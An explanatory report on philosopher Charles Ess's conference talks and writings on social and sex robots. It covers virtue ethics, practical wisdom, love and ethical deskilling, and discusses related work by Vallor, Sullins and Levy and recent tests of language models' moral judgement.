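# Charles Ess's Robophilosophy and IACAP talks on social robots and human flourishing

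## Who is Charles Ess, and what did he present at these conferences?

Charles Ess is a philosopher and media scholar, long at the University of Oslo, who writes about how social robots affect the people who live with them. These robots are built to interact with people socially, for instance as companions, carers or partners. Ess asks whether someone who spends years with one becomes a better or worse person and has a better or worse life. He addressed versions of this question at the Robophilosophy conferences, which began in Aarhus, Denmark, in 2014, and at meetings of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP).

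Ess studied the internet before he turned to robots. *Robophilosophy* (2014), Aarhus University's programme book for the first conference, describes him as a professor of media studies at Oslo and emeritus professor of philosophy and religion at Drury University in the United States, who had just spent a year as guest professor of philosophy in Vienna. By then he had written a textbook, *Digital Media Ethics*, and had surveyed the growth of internet research with William Dutton. He had also worked on research ethics, religion online and the comparison of ethical traditions across cultures. His work on robots reflects his media background, starting with a session on communication theory.

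### Character, judgement and autonomy

Ess argues from virtue ethics, which asks what sort of person to become and which abilities, or virtues, a good life requires. People acquire virtues by practice, much as they acquire a craft. In the workshop description he wrote for Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy 2016 / TRANSOR 2016* (2016), Ess treated love and care as virtues, habits of excellence that people have to cultivate and cannot take for granted as part of human nature. If love is an ability rather than only a feeling, the company people keep affects whether they ever acquire it, so a robot lover could be worse than a poor substitute for a human one.

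The aim of acquiring virtues is flourishing (*eudaimonia* in Greek), a contented life in which a person's abilities develop over time. A man might be content with a machine companion and still not flourish, because his abilities aren't developing.

In duty-based ethics, of which Kant's is the standard example, rules require or forbid acts regardless of who is acting. Virtue ethics is about the kind of person someone becomes by acting in a certain way, and it relies on good judgement in situations the rules don't cover.

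That judgement is called *phronēsis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge what is right in a particular situation and to learn from mistakes. Ess likes to illustrate it with the steersman from Plato's *Republic*. A good steersman has a feel for what is possible with this ship in this weather, which no handbook settles in advance, and he notices his mistakes and corrects his course. The word "cybernetics" also comes from the Greek for steersman, *kybernētēs*, which makes the example pointed in a debate about machines. An autopilot corrects a ship's course too, so if phronēsis is to separate people from machines, the difference has to lie in judging where the ship ought to go and what counts as an error.

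Autonomy, the last of the basic ideas, is a person's capacity to govern their own life. Ess bases equality, respect and the right to disobey on it, and illustrates it with Antigone. In Sophocles' play, Creon, the ruler of Thebes, forbids anyone to bury Antigone's brother, who died attacking the city. She knows about the order and that the penalty is death, but buries him anyway. The chorus calls her *autonomos*, living by her own law. Antigone defends herself by appealing to the unwritten laws of the gods, so she could serve just as well as a heroine of duty, but Ess only needs her as an example of someone who understands a command, judges it to be wrong, and refuses to obey it.

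### Robophilosophy and IACAP

Johanna Seibt, Raul Hakli and Marco Nørskov organised the first Robophilosophy conference at Aarhus University in August 2014. The term "robo-ethics" was then ten years old, and philosophers were already discussing robots at other conferences, mostly under the headings of ethics and philosophy of mind. The three organisers wanted to bring together every branch of philosophy, including metaphysics, aesthetics and the philosophy of religion. In their welcome, they picked out themes that ran through the 46 talks. One was whether there are human capacities that no machine can simulate, and in what sense of "simulate". Another was whether existing concepts of social interaction could describe dealings with a robot or philosophers needed new ones. They expected the public to care most about a third theme, whether people should want social robots at all, given their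 goals as human beings.

Ess's work belongs mainly to that last theme, though it depends on an answer to the first. The organisers also suggested that if social interaction stops being distinctively human, philosophy may have to change from an inquiry into the human condition into a general theory of interactions. Ess takes the opposite approach, using robots to work out what is distinctive about being human.

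By the second conference, in October 2016, Seibt and Nørskov described the field as philosophy "of, for, and by social robotics". They argued in their welcome that researchers could not wait to find out what robots can do before deciding what robots should do, so the factual and ethical questions had to stay closely connected. They ran that meeting jointly with TRANSOR, a network of 89 humanities researchers working on social robots. The third conference moved to Vienna in February 2018, where Mark Coeckelbergh, Janina Loh and Michael Funk shifted the theme towards politics, work and public space. The series has continued every two years. *On Metamorphoses in the Factory*, the first of several news posts about it, covers the 2024 meeting back in Aarhus, for which the organisers announced more than 100 research talks.

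IACAP covers more than robots. Its members also study what computation is and its role in science. In June 2015 it held its annual meeting jointly with the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology at the University of Delaware, with 31 presentations and six symposia on subjects from big data and surveillance to autonomous machines.

The two audiences overlapped heavily. John Sullins and Luciano Floridi, who both gave plenary lectures at Aarhus in 2014, had both won IACAP awards. Sullins moderated Ess's symposium in Delaware, and the two philosophers who sat on it with Ess, Shannon Vallor and Mariarosaria Taddeo, also took part in his Aarhus workshop the following year. Because this small circle had been talking to one another for years, agreement among them is weaker evidence than the number of names might suggest.

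### What he presented, and what survives of it

Ess organised sessions at these conferences about as often as he spoke. In 2014 he introduced a panel, and in 2015 he took part in the IACAP symposium on sex robots and virtue. In 2016 he convened a workshop on artificial phronesis (Sullins's term for a machine approximation of practical wisdom), gave one of its talks, and published a four-page paper, *Phronēsis for Machine Ethics*, in the proceedings. His chapter on robots, sexuality and "the arts of being human" appeared in a book edited by Nørskov. The book is dated 2016, though Ess dated it 2015 in his note in the 2016 programme.

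University of Vienna's *Robophilosophy 2018 / TRANSOR 2018* (2018) lists Ess as convener of a second workshop on phronēsis at the Vienna meeting, with Sullins, Vincent Müller, Anne Gerdes and a group around Selmer Bringsjord as speakers. It also lists him as co-author, with Rikke Toft Nørgård and Niamh Ní Bhroin, of a paper on robot teachers.

Unlike the others, that paper is about design. The three authors began with Saya, a robot that looked like a young woman, which a Japanese school tried out in a classroom in 2009. Saya could display six basic emotions, take the register and order pupils to be quiet. They then looked at ARTIE, a robot teacher at Oxford Brookes University, and drew on a first empirical study of it to propose a "phronetic model" for designing such machines, with the aim of helping learners flourish. So Ess does not rule out robots in activities that form people's character.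 He was willing to help specify one for the classroom, provided that the design put the pupils' growth first. The abstract gives the model's purpose but not its parts, so it is unclear how a designer would tell a phronetic robot teacher from an ordinary one.

Vienna is Ess's last confirmed appearance at Robophilosophy. The sources for this report don't record him at the 2020, 2022, 2024 or 2026 meetings, though he may have attended. His topic stayed on the agenda. Aarhus University's *Getting comfortable with robots* announced a 2024 panel on artificial phronesis, moderated by the cognitive scientist Robin Zebrowski. The 2015 symposium is Ess's only confirmed appearance at IACAP on this subject.

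Ess's fullest later statement was a keynote he gave online for Tübingen in 2021, outside both conferences. The University of Tübingen announced it in *Virtues, Robots and Good Lives*, and Ess published it in 2023 as a chapter in Janina Loh and Wulf Loh's *Social Robotics and the Good Life*. He also presented related material in a Stockholm seminar, *Flourishing in a Datafied Society*, and a recorded lecture, *Digital love and sex*.

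| Date | Venue | Title and role | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Robophilosophy, Aarhus | "Communication-theoretic Issues in Social Robotics" (introduced the panel) | Abstract |
| June 2015 | IACAP joint meeting, Delaware | "Sex, Virtue, and Robots" (symposium speaker) | One report of the conference |
| October 2016 | Robophilosophy, Aarhus | "Phronēsis, Love, and 'Complete Sex'" (talk in a workshop he convened) | Abstracts of the talk and the workshop |
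| 2016 | Proceedings of the same conference | "Phronēsis for Machine Ethics? Can Robots Perform Ethical Judgments?" | Four-page paper |
| 2016 | Book edited by Nørskov | "What's Love Got to Do with It?" | Full chapter |
| February 2018 | Robophilosophy, Vienna | "Phronēsis and Computation" (convened the workshop) | Abstract |
| February 2018 | Robophilosophy, Vienna | "Robot Teachers" (co-author) | Abstract |
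| 2021 | Tübingen, online (neither series) | "Virtues, Robots and Good Lives: Who Cares?" (keynote) | Abstract, and a full chapter from 2023 |

The last column matters because an abstract records only what a speaker intended to argue, some time before the event. It is too short to set out the steps of the argument, and it can't include the audience's objections. The chapters are therefore the main source for the detail of Ess's reasoning, while the abstracts are mostly useful for showing when he took up an idea and alongside whom.

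### The 2014 panel

The panel met on the afternoon of Thursday 21 August 2014. Ess was then editing a special issue of the *International Journal of Social Robotics* with two of the other speakers, Satomi Sugiyama and Michaela Pfadenhauer. He opened with an overview of the issue and of where the research might go next, and then introduced three papers. The arguments in those papers are their authors' own, so the panel shows only which questions Ess thought worth discussing.

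Eleanor Sandry, of Curtin University in Australia, argued that people can treat a robot as social even if it doesn't resemble a person or an animal, contrary to what designers of companion robots tend to assume. Her examples were bomb-disposal robots and AUR, a robotic desk lamp. She argued that people who work alongside these machines come to treat them as partners that communicate, through a "tempered" anthropomorphism in which they attribute a few human or animal traits to the machine but remain aware of what it is. She thought this was ethically preferable to building imitation humans, because people still recognize that the machine is different and respect the things it can do that they can't. Her evidence is about how people interpret the lamp, and gives no reason to think the lamp has any social capacity of its own. That may be enough for Ess's purposes, since a robot could affect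 its owner's habits long before anyone built one that passed for human.

Sugiyama and Nello Barile went further and applied the idea of social robots to software with no robot body, namely the song-identification app Shazam and the music streaming service Spotify. Borrowing the phrase "ubiquitous social roboting" from the sociologist Leopoldina Fortunati, they argued that algorithms on a phone can shape and even "automate" their users' emotions and taste, so that people end up carrying "traces of robots" around with them. This reverses the usual worry that machines are growing more like people. The paper is also close to Ess's interest in character, since taste is something people train. But it is a theoretical paper that did not measure whether anyone's taste had changed, and it extends the term "social robot" well beyond machines that interact with people socially. A reader who rejects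 that broader use can still treat the worry about taste as a question of media ethics.

The third paper drew on fieldwork by Pfadenhauer and Christoph Dukat, sociologists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who were studying Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal. Care homes in Germany were using it mainly for "activation therapy", to stimulate elderly people with dementia. In a long-term ethnography of one residential care centre, Pfadenhauer and Dukat filmed how professional carers handled the robot in their sessions. They started from the hypothesis that what a technology is emerges only in use, so nobody can say at the design stage what it will be. On this view, Paro's fur and sensors matter in combination with what carers have heard about the robot and learned from working with it.

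Pfadenhauer and Dukat found that the carers used the seal, Paro, both as something to talk about and as a way to observe how residents responded to it. They considered the observational use especially relevant to dementia. It created what they called an "optional" setting for communication, which could last for a relatively long time. "Optional" presumably means that people could talk but did not have to, which would help someone who finds conversation hard to keep up.

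In this account the carer stays in the room and does the skilled part of the work. The title of their forthcoming journal article, "Technical Assistant or Assistance by Means of Technology?", puts the issue well, and their observations favour the second description. The abstract doesn't give the number of residents or sessions, and the study, an ethnography of a single home, has no comparison group. It can show what these carers did with Paro, but not whether the residents were better off for it or whether a home short of staff would leave residents alone with the robot.

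It also doesn't address a complaint that the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, of Aarhus, had discussed in the same room the day before. The complaint was that elderly people who grow fond of Paro, a robot seal, are being sentimental, in the bad sense of misrepresenting the world in order to enjoy a feeling. Rodogno replied that people have apparently genuine emotions about fictional characters they fully know are imaginary. If there is nothing wrong with that, affection for a robot seal can be genuine too. But the comparison depends on the person knowing that the seal is a machine, and someone with advanced dementia may not know this.

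## Why does Ess think a robot cannot love or judge as a person does?

Ess thinks that loving someone requires consciousness, freedom and practical judgement, and that robots have none of these. He put the argument most compactly in a talk at his own Aarhus workshop in October 2016. His 2023 chapter explains its terms more fully.

### The argument of the 2016 talk

Ess took the term "complete sex" from "Better Sex", a 1975 essay by the American philosopher Sara Ruddick. She meant sex marked by mutual embodied desire and by respect between equals. With its steps numbered, the argument of Ess's *Phronēsis, Love, and "Complete Sex"* runs as follows:

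1. Complete sex requires first-person consciousness, genuine emotion, mutual desire, equal respect and phronēsis (practical wisdom) in both partners.
2. Computation cannot produce first-person consciousness, genuine emotion or phronēsis.
3. A robot has only the capacities that computation can give it.
4. A robot therefore lacks all three, and without them it can neither desire its partner nor respect that partner as an equal.
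5. So sex with a robot cannot be complete sex.
6. Good sex demands less, so a robot may be able to offer it.

Ess's argument depends on the unstated assumption that a robot has only what computation can give it. Someone who thinks feeling depends on the right kind of body could agree that no program feels anything and still hope that a robot with such a body could feel.

He also wrote that these capacities "remain" computationally intractable, which could mean that they are beyond current technology or that they always will be. In a 2016 interview with Motherboard, he relied partly on a Stanford expert group's forecast that robots would still lack this kind of consciousness in 2030. The forecast supports only the first, weaker reading.

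As Ess presents it, Ruddick's account of complete sex requires more than two people wanting each other equally. It begins with a consciousness that is aware of itself and of the world, including the beloved, and is capable of moral action and critical reflection. Emotion and bodily desire are bound up with that consciousness, and neither partner may feign them. If Anna wants Ben, she must also want him to desire her desire, and he must want the same from her. If Ben goes along out of kindness, he may give her pleasure and even tenderness, but he doesn't give her the desire that Ruddick's account requires.

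Ruddick thought that desire of this kind encourages people to regard each other as free, and therefore as equals. Ess connects this with Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. A shopper may use a cashier to pay for groceries, as long as the shopper still respects the cashier as a person. The rule is harder to follow during sex, because desire can overwhelm people until they see the other person as "meat".

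Ruddick knew that few encounters meet all her conditions, and she did not condemn the rest. Partners whose desire is unequal can still have good sex if they respect each other. Ess counts love as a virtue partly because the full conditions are hard to meet.

Ess concedes that robots can offer good sex, but this is questionable on Ruddick's account. Good sex, as she describes it, still involves respect between autonomous persons, and Ess denies that a robot is an autonomous person. In 2023 he gave therapy and help for some disabled people as acceptable uses, but he also admitted that her account offers little reason to respect a machine without autonomy. He looked for such a reason in an ethics of care.

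### A companion robot, condition by condition

Most sex robots on sale when Dehnert (2022) wrote *Sex With Robots and Human-Machine Sexualities* were expensive dolls with a robotic head that could talk, move its eyes and change its expression. Buyers set the personality through an app and could add touch sensors. Suppose a manufacturer connects such a head to a current language model. The owner comes home from his brother's funeral, and the robot says it missed him and asks whether he would like to talk or sit quietly.

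The consciousness that Ess requires is the capacity for inner awareness of oneself and of having emotions and desires. A language model learns sentences like "I missed you" from text by people who did miss someone, so it could produce them without feeling anything. Ess cites a "settled position" in AI that machines have no such awareness, but his source is a personal communication from Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. One researcher's word is weak support for a statement about a whole field. Bringsjord also has a strong view of his own. According to his speaker's biography in Aarhus University's *Plenary talks*, he claims to have deduced that the human mind will forever be superior to such machines.

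Genuine emotion also depends on inner life, though engineers can build more than an outward display of it. *Robots, Love, and Sex* (Sullins, 2012) describes Lovotics, a project in Singapore whose robots run a software "endocrine system" with simulated dopamine, serotonin, endorphin and oxytocin. In such a robot, simulated oxytocin might fall while its owner was out and rise when he returned, so its greeting would reflect a real change inside the machine. Ess would presumably still call the emotion fake, because the machine doesn't feel the change.

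Ess uses "desire" to mean a felt bodily want, not just outward signs such as taking the initiative or responding to touch. The robot would also have to care whether its owner welcomed its desire. Designers could imitate this too. Sullins suggested that a robot might regularly ask its owner how close he felt to it, using a psychological test made of overlapping circles, and adjust its behaviour until the score rose. He did not think this would show love, any more than a thermostat shows that it cares about a household by keeping it warm.

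The robot can show part of what respect involves by stopping when its owner asks and not manipulating him. But Ess wants respect between equals who each govern their own lives, and this owner chose the robot's personality in an app. The language model may refuse some requests, but the company that trained it strongly influenced which ones. A defender of the robot could answer that parents and teachers shape people's refusals too. Ess's use of Antigone suggests a reply, since she examined Creon's order and rejected it for reasons she accepted as her own.

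Phronēsis, or practical judgment, is the easiest of Ess's conditions to test by observing behavior. Offering the owner a choice between talk and silence was tactful, for example, and observers could compare it with what a good friend would have done. Progress in AI is therefore more likely to affect this part of Ess's argument than the parts about inner life.

### Levy's case and the charge of deception

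David Levy, author of the 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots*, thinks convincing behaviour is enough reason to accept that a robot loves someone. He expects that by 2050 there will be robots people fall in love with and want to marry. Dehnert places Ess between enthusiasts like Levy and those who want to abolish sex robots. In a passage Sullins quotes, Levy compares love to temperature. If a robot says it feels hot and the room is warmer than usual, people accept that it does. If the same robot says "I love you" and the rest of its behaviour fits, Levy sees no good reason to doubt that statement either.

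Levy's comparison between feeling hot and feeling love is weak, even though he can point out that people never observe one another's feelings directly and have to infer love from conduct. "I feel hot" may mean only that a sensor has detected heat, and a thermometer can confirm that the room is hot, but nobody has a comparable instrument for love.

Sullins adds that people are bad at recognising love even in other people. He cites the psychologists Gilbert and Jones, whose subjects tended to believe a declaration of love even when it followed a plea to "just tell me that you love me". An owner's conviction that his robot loves him is therefore poor evidence that it does. Sullins accepts that this doesn't prove robot love impossible. The finding also gives people reason to doubt human lovers, yet few would conclude that human love is unreal. The finding counts against Levy's inference, but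 Ess needs the stronger claim that the robot feels nothing.

Sullins also makes a moral objection based on human psychology, which Ess adopted, apparently first in his 2016 chapter "What's Love Got to Do with It?". Evolution has inclined people to see minds in objects and to care for other creatures. A robot lover works by triggering those inclinations, and Sullins argues that exploiting them shows disrespect for human agency. He accepts some emotional design, but wants designers to aim for friendship before romance, to avoid suggesting more feeling than the machine has, and never to build robots that manipulate people by lying to them. He is especially wary of robots that pass for human, and less worried about those that use expressions and gestures but still look like machines.

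Some critics told Sullins that human lovers lie all the time. He answered that lying isn't right just because it is common, and that people can demand better from engineers. Ess told Motherboard that buyers will know the affection is fake because they bought or rented the robot. If so, it is hard to say that anyone has deceived them. Sullins could still object to the exploitation, since people devoted hours to their Tamagotchis, the electronic toy pets, presumably without thinking them alive. Ess's own complaint doesn't depend on deception. He thinks that in the long run people want someone to genuinely desire them, and an owner who knows that his robot is faking also knows that it doesn't desire him.

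Sullins has a further objection that would hold even if Levy were right about the robot's feelings. He takes from Plato's *Symposium* the idea that lovers only partly know what they need, and learn the rest through a partner who differs from them and sometimes rejects them. An owner can't learn much from a robot that reflects his own preferences. A manufacturer could build a robot that argues, but the owner could probably turn that off.

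### Can practical wisdom be computed?

In the title of his 2016 proceedings paper, Ess asked whether robots can make ethical judgements. In his talk at the same conference he implied that they can't, at least in the full sense, and he gave his reasons in a 2023 chapter. There he cites Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist behind the early chatbot ELIZA, who distinguished judgement from calculation in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He also cites Katharina Zweig, a bioinformatician whose 2019 book has a German title meaning "An algorithm has no sense of tact". Zweig argues that, because of how engineers design and build these systems, they cannot replicate qualitative judgements that depend on context, so people must make those judgements for them. Both books are older than today's language models, and Ess reports their conclusions with little of the reasoning behind them,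 so his chapter doesn't give a reader who doubts the premise enough to settle the matter.

Groff and Symons (2023) argue more directly, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, that exercising phronēsis is neither following rules nor generalising. If so, a traditional program can't have phronēsis, because it follows rules, and neither can a machine-learning system, because it generalises from examples. Sullins gives a reason to take this seriously in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, the abstract of his 2018 plenary lecture. He argues that any real situation of consequence comes only once in a person's life, so no record of past cases is wholly sufficient for deducing what to do.

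People also rely on past experience to handle new situations, so the argument depends on what people add to experience that a machine cannot. Anne Gerdes, a philosopher at the University of Southern Denmark, suggested an answer at Ess's Vienna workshop. In her abstract for Aarhus University's *Phronēsis and Computation*, she pointed out that a promise limits what a person can do later, and that a wise person knows how much to risk. Her example is the biblical Jephthah, who promised to sacrifice whoever first met him on his return, and was met by his daughter. People become wise partly by taking such risks and learning from them, but the companion robot gives up nothing when it promises to be there tomorrow. Gerdes thought a machine might reach correct ethical verdicts but would presumably never learn from taking such risks.

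In his 2016 plenary at Aarhus, Bringsjord described phronēsis as practical reasoning that is holistic, affective, balanced and creative. Engineers can't build anything from such an informal description, so he proposed a first formalisation, drawing on Aristotle, Kant and his own account inspired by Leibniz. He concluded that nobody can engineer a truly phronetic robot, but that a "zombie" one is possible, and he promised videos of one from his laboratory. In philosophy, a zombie behaves like a person but has no inner experience. Gerdes took a similar view that year in *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, arguing that engineers might eventually build a robot with "as if" phronēsis, but that it would not be an ethical agent.

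Bringsjord, who thanked Ess for his suggestions, also answers "no", but his zombie robot is still a problem for Ess's argument. If the robot can do everything a wise person does, it lacks only consciousness. Ess already lists consciousness as a separate condition, so phronēsis would add nothing to the case against robots. How far such a robot can match a wise person is a separate question, and the abstract doesn't describe what the robot in the videos did.

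Sullins is more hopeful about artificial phronēsis. He told the Vienna conference that designers have to solve the problem, because a robot without phronēsis could never have meaningful relations with people. He thought a way to do so might come from the American philosopher John Dewey, who tried to explain phronēsis as a natural capacity. If Dewey succeeded, other kinds of agents might have it too, though Sullins left open whether these include robots.

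Vallor had been more cautious in 2016, in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*. She found something close to creative strategy in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, but no grasp of the world in which people play the game. She did not expect anyone to build artificial phronēsis in the foreseeable future, but she thought it useful as an ideal because it gives researchers a reason to criticise designs that reduce ethics to rigid rules.

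Sullins and Vallor returned to the subject on the 2024 Aarhus panel, with Robin Zebrowski, the roboticist Antonio Chella and Eli McGraw, a doctoral student. The panel's abstract, on Aarhus University's website, connects artificial phronēsis with "inner speech", a robot's running commentary to itself, which could help people understand what it is doing. The abstract also proposes that artificial phronēsis could take an interaction "beyond mere simulation into enaction". This seems to mean that the person and robot would make sense of a situation together, so it would matter less whether the robot has phronēsis on its own. The abstract announces a discussion and gives no evidence that any robot can do this.

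In 2023 Ess accepted that machine approximations of practical judgement, such as Sullins's, might exist, but objected that they would lack the autonomy underlying such judgement. This objection is easier to defend than the claim about computation, because a machine that judges well does not refute it. But the argument then depends on whether machines govern themselves rather than on what they can compute.

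### How well do current systems judge?

Researchers have recently tested whether language models can make context-sensitive judgements, with mixed results. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with lay people. On 12 published moral stories, nearly 600 assessors rated every model as good as the lay people or better. The researchers then used 12 new stories that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details, and three of the six models did worse than lay people at picking out those facts. The researchers estimated that the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would beat a lay answer in about 41 per cent of comparisons. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people. The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several for each story but took each model's first response.

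This seemed to support Ess, since noticing what matters in a messy situation is a large part of phronēsis. A year later, an overlapping team got a result more favourable to the models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated emotional story or an old chat. The distractions often changed how many morally relevant features a model listed, but had little effect on their content. The similarity between a model's answers averaged 0.80 to 0.86, against about 0.61 for answers to unrelated cases. The test measures consistency, so a model that always gave the same bland answer could pass it. The researchers also warn that reasoning about written cases does not establish good judgement in practice.

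A wise person also changes their mind when circumstances call for it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and varied the details. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average they responded most to an explicit statement of the good consequences and least to a close relationship with the person affected. The order was reversed in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, where closeness shifted answers by about 12 points and consequences by about 8.

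That difference matters for a robot lover, which would have to understand what a close relationship permits and requires. But the survey was small, and people who break rules for their families do not always judge wisely, so the models' answers may sometimes be better.

Even excellent answers would not show how a model arrived at them. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that appropriate answers don't show the understanding or concern that normally lie behind a person's judgement. Tests with distracting details give some evidence of competence, but none of the concern that the owner back from the funeral would hope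 for.

If models come to match wise people on every such test, in practice as well as on paper, Ess could hardly maintain that good judgement is beyond computation, and would have to rely on his argument about autonomy. His conclusion about complete sex would still hold, because each of Ruddick's conditions is necessary. A robot might judge perfectly when its owner needs silence, yet feel no desire for him and have no freedom to leave. If engineers supplied the desire and the autonomy as well, Ess told Motherboard, such machines would have rights. Sullins similarly argues that designing a "love slave" to want its position would not clear its owner of slavery. On their view, nobody should sell a robot for sex if it met all the conditions for complete sex.

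## What do people lose if robots take over care and companionship?

Ess worries that people who leave love and care to machines will gradually become worse at loving and caring for one another, even if the machines feel nothing. He took much of this argument from Shannon Vallor. Researchers could test this prediction, unlike his claims about robot consciousness.

### The arts of being human

The phrase "the arts of being human", from the subtitle of Ess's 2016 chapter, fits his view of virtues as abilities that people learn by practice. In his later chapter in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, Ess follows Vallor in counting patience, perseverance, empathy, trust and love among these abilities. He argues that people who lack them cannot sustain deep friendships, marriages or the work of raising children.

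Ess asks readers to remember being dragged, as small children, to visit a very old grandmother. A four-year-old has almost no patience for such a visit, but an adult who has made many may have learned to sit through a slow story, and perhaps to enjoy it. Ess thinks these abilities take a lifetime to develop. He compares them to what musicians and gamers learn when they stick with a difficult score or game.

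Loving someone takes practice at respecting wishes that differ from one's own, and a robot without wishes can't give its owner that practice. Van Grunsven (2022) points out in *Anticipating Sex Robots* that Realbotix advertises its sex robot Harmony as "infinitely patient". David Levy expects owners to be able to adjust the friction in the relationship as they like. Such a partner might be a relief to someone who has been badly treated, but its owner would never need to be patient in return.

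Van Grunsven also argues that critics, including Ess, accept the manufacturers' framing of the product and make it seem more credible when they ask whether a sex robot could be a good companion. She adds that they neglect the technology itself, which collects intimate data through networked software. Her complaint applies fairly well to Ess's argument about complete sex, but less to his worry about abilities, since an owner could lose those whether or not the robot was good company. Her point about data may strengthen that worry, because a company that profits from intimate data has a reason to keep the owner talking to the robot.

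### How ethical deskilling works

Sociologists used "deskilling" to describe what happens to workers when a machine takes over the skilled part of their job. Vallor applied the idea to moral abilities. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she observed that philosophers writing about care robots had neglected what caring does for the caregiver. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she extended the idea to soldiers and autonomous weapons.

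She starts from the claim that care is a skill. In a passage Ess quotes, she writes that people must learn how to care "in the right ways, at the right times and places". They learn by trying to meet the needs of particular people, getting it wrong and trying again, so they need someone nearby to care for. If a robot meets those needs instead, people who already care well get out of practice, and people who have never had to care for anyone don't learn. Someone who becomes less patient with a sick parent may also become less patient with a friend or a child.

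Vallor's argument is weakest where it moves from losing one chance to practice care to losing the ability to care. A nurse who no longer takes temperatures by hand still has plenty of chances to look after patients. Deskilling requires the machine to take away so much practice that too little is left to keep the skill, and Vallor's argument gives no estimate of how much is enough.

In his 2016 talk, Ess warned of a loss of virtues "if we only have robots as sex partners", and said that people whose only lover is a zombie risk becoming zombies themselves. In 2023 he again saw the danger in handing over care entirely, and he accepted some uses of sex robots, such as therapy. Both times, the harm he described came from replacing people, so it would hardly apply to a robot owner who also had a human partner.

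Ess (2025) is much gloomier. In an essay on how AI might change people by 2035, he wrote that the more people offload their abilities to AI systems, the more they undermine those abilities. On this view, even partial use does some damage. He added the term "no-skilling", meaning that the next generation never gets the chance to acquire an ability. One of his examples is students who have ChatGPT summarise their reading and write their essays. He compares them to Kierkegaard's schoolboys, who copied the answers from the back of the book and thought they had cheated the teacher.

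Ess also argues in the essay that democracy is at stake, because citizens need patience, care, courage and judgement to take part in it. But he offers little evidence that these abilities are declining. He cites Vallor's 2010 work on how social media threatened patience, perseverance and empathy, and says it has become "painfully clear" that such abilities have diminished further. He gives no measurements, and he says he hopes he is mistaken.

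### A carer and a robot

Suppose Ruth looks after her father, who has had a stroke. She gets a robot to move him from his bed to his chair, and her back stops hurting. She loses a little practice, because when she lifted him herself she had to warn him, wait until he was ready and notice if he winced. But she can do most of that standing next to the robot. She is also less tired at breakfast and less likely to snap at him. So far the robot has probably made her a better carer. Vallor thinks carebots could, in some settings, help people sustain their caring or even enrich it.

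A year later Ruth lets the robot keep her father company in the evenings. He tells it about the boatyard where he used to work, often the same story, and it sounds interested every time. Ruth had found those evenings hard, but she had learned from them that he told the story when he was frightened about his health, and that he would talk about the hospital afterwards but not before. Now she gets no practice at listening while bored, working out what is worrying him or deciding whether to bring it up. Her son, who used to sit with them, never starts to learn these skills, which Ess calls no-skilling.

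Most of the loss comes when a robot takes over the conversation, because Ruth then stops noticing what her father needs and judging what to do about it, and so loses practice in caring. A lifting robot could do similar damage if it let her stay out of his room altogether. A talking robot might do none if she used it with him, as carers did when they brought the robot seal Paro into their sessions with residents, staying in the room and watching. If Ruth spends her free evenings with a lonely neighbour, she may get as much practice in caring as before, although her father gets less of her company.

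Whether carers have that choice depends partly on money and staffing. Vallor (2020), in her Robophilosophy keynote *Flourishing Isn't Free*, welcomed the field's move from merely limiting risks to imagining different worlds in which people might flourish with robots. But she argued that the field had not yet reckoned with the "moral and social debt" already built up in existing robots and in the wider culture of innovation. In Ruth's case, this suggests asking who decided that a daughter had to choose between a bad back and a robot. A family with paid help might use the same robot and lose much less.

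### The 2015 symposium

At the Delaware symposium "Sex, Virtue, and Robots", Ess, Vallor and Taddeo discussed with the audience what sex robots might displace. The only record of the discussion is a philosopher's conference report, which paraphrases the speakers.

People had used sex dolls and masturbation aids for years, so the panel had to explain what was new about sex robots. The difference was supposed to be AI, which would make the encounter interactive and perhaps seem intimate. The panellists largely agreed that occasional sex with a robot was not intrinsically wrong, but they worried about what would happen if it replaced sex with people.

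Ess feared that people would miss out on complete sex, since a robot without practical wisdom and real autonomy could not take part in it. Taddeo was concerned about *eros*, the maddening kind of love that Plato discusses, which she thought shapes the character of anyone who experiences it. She also worried that female sex robots might reinforce unrealistic stereotypes of women and encourage misogyny, as she thought pornography already does, and that relying on robots for sex might complicate people's romantic relationships.

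Vallor was more interested in sexual maturity. Human bodies are hairy, moist and imperfect, and sexually immature people react to them with fear and disgust. Sex with other people, good or bad, helps them get over this. Vallor associated failing to get over it with racism, misogyny and self-loathing, and thought it could hold back virtues closely connected to the body, such as empathy, care and courage. A robot with a flawless body would give people sexual satisfaction without helping them overcome their fear and disgust.

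Deborah Johnson, one of the conference's keynote speakers, questioned this from the audience. She suggested that if people stopped having sex with each other, they might no longer need these virtues in their sexual lives, and might still develop them in other ways for other parts of life. A world without traditional sex, or the virtues learned through it, could then be as good as the present one.

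Vallor replied that the virtues people learn through sex are useful well beyond it, so people would feel their loss elsewhere. This answers Johnson's suggestion that the virtues might become unnecessary, but it may even support her other suggestion, that people could learn them in other ways. If empathy and courage matter in so much of life, people presumably practise them there too. Changing a baby's nappy or washing a sick parent also teaches people not to be disgusted by bodies. Vallor would need to show that sex teaches something these activities can't, and it would be odd to conclude that people who never have sex remain morally immature.

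The philosopher who wrote the report thought Vallor's reply was probably right, but added that the issue ultimately depends on psychological facts about which experiences people need to acquire a given trait. He also wanted people to compare what a new technology adds with what it displaces, while accepting that some gains and losses can't be measured on the same scale. Johnson's objection is less of a problem for Ess and Taddeo than for Vallor, because if complete sex and eros are valuable in themselves, people who miss out on them lose something, whatever else they learn.

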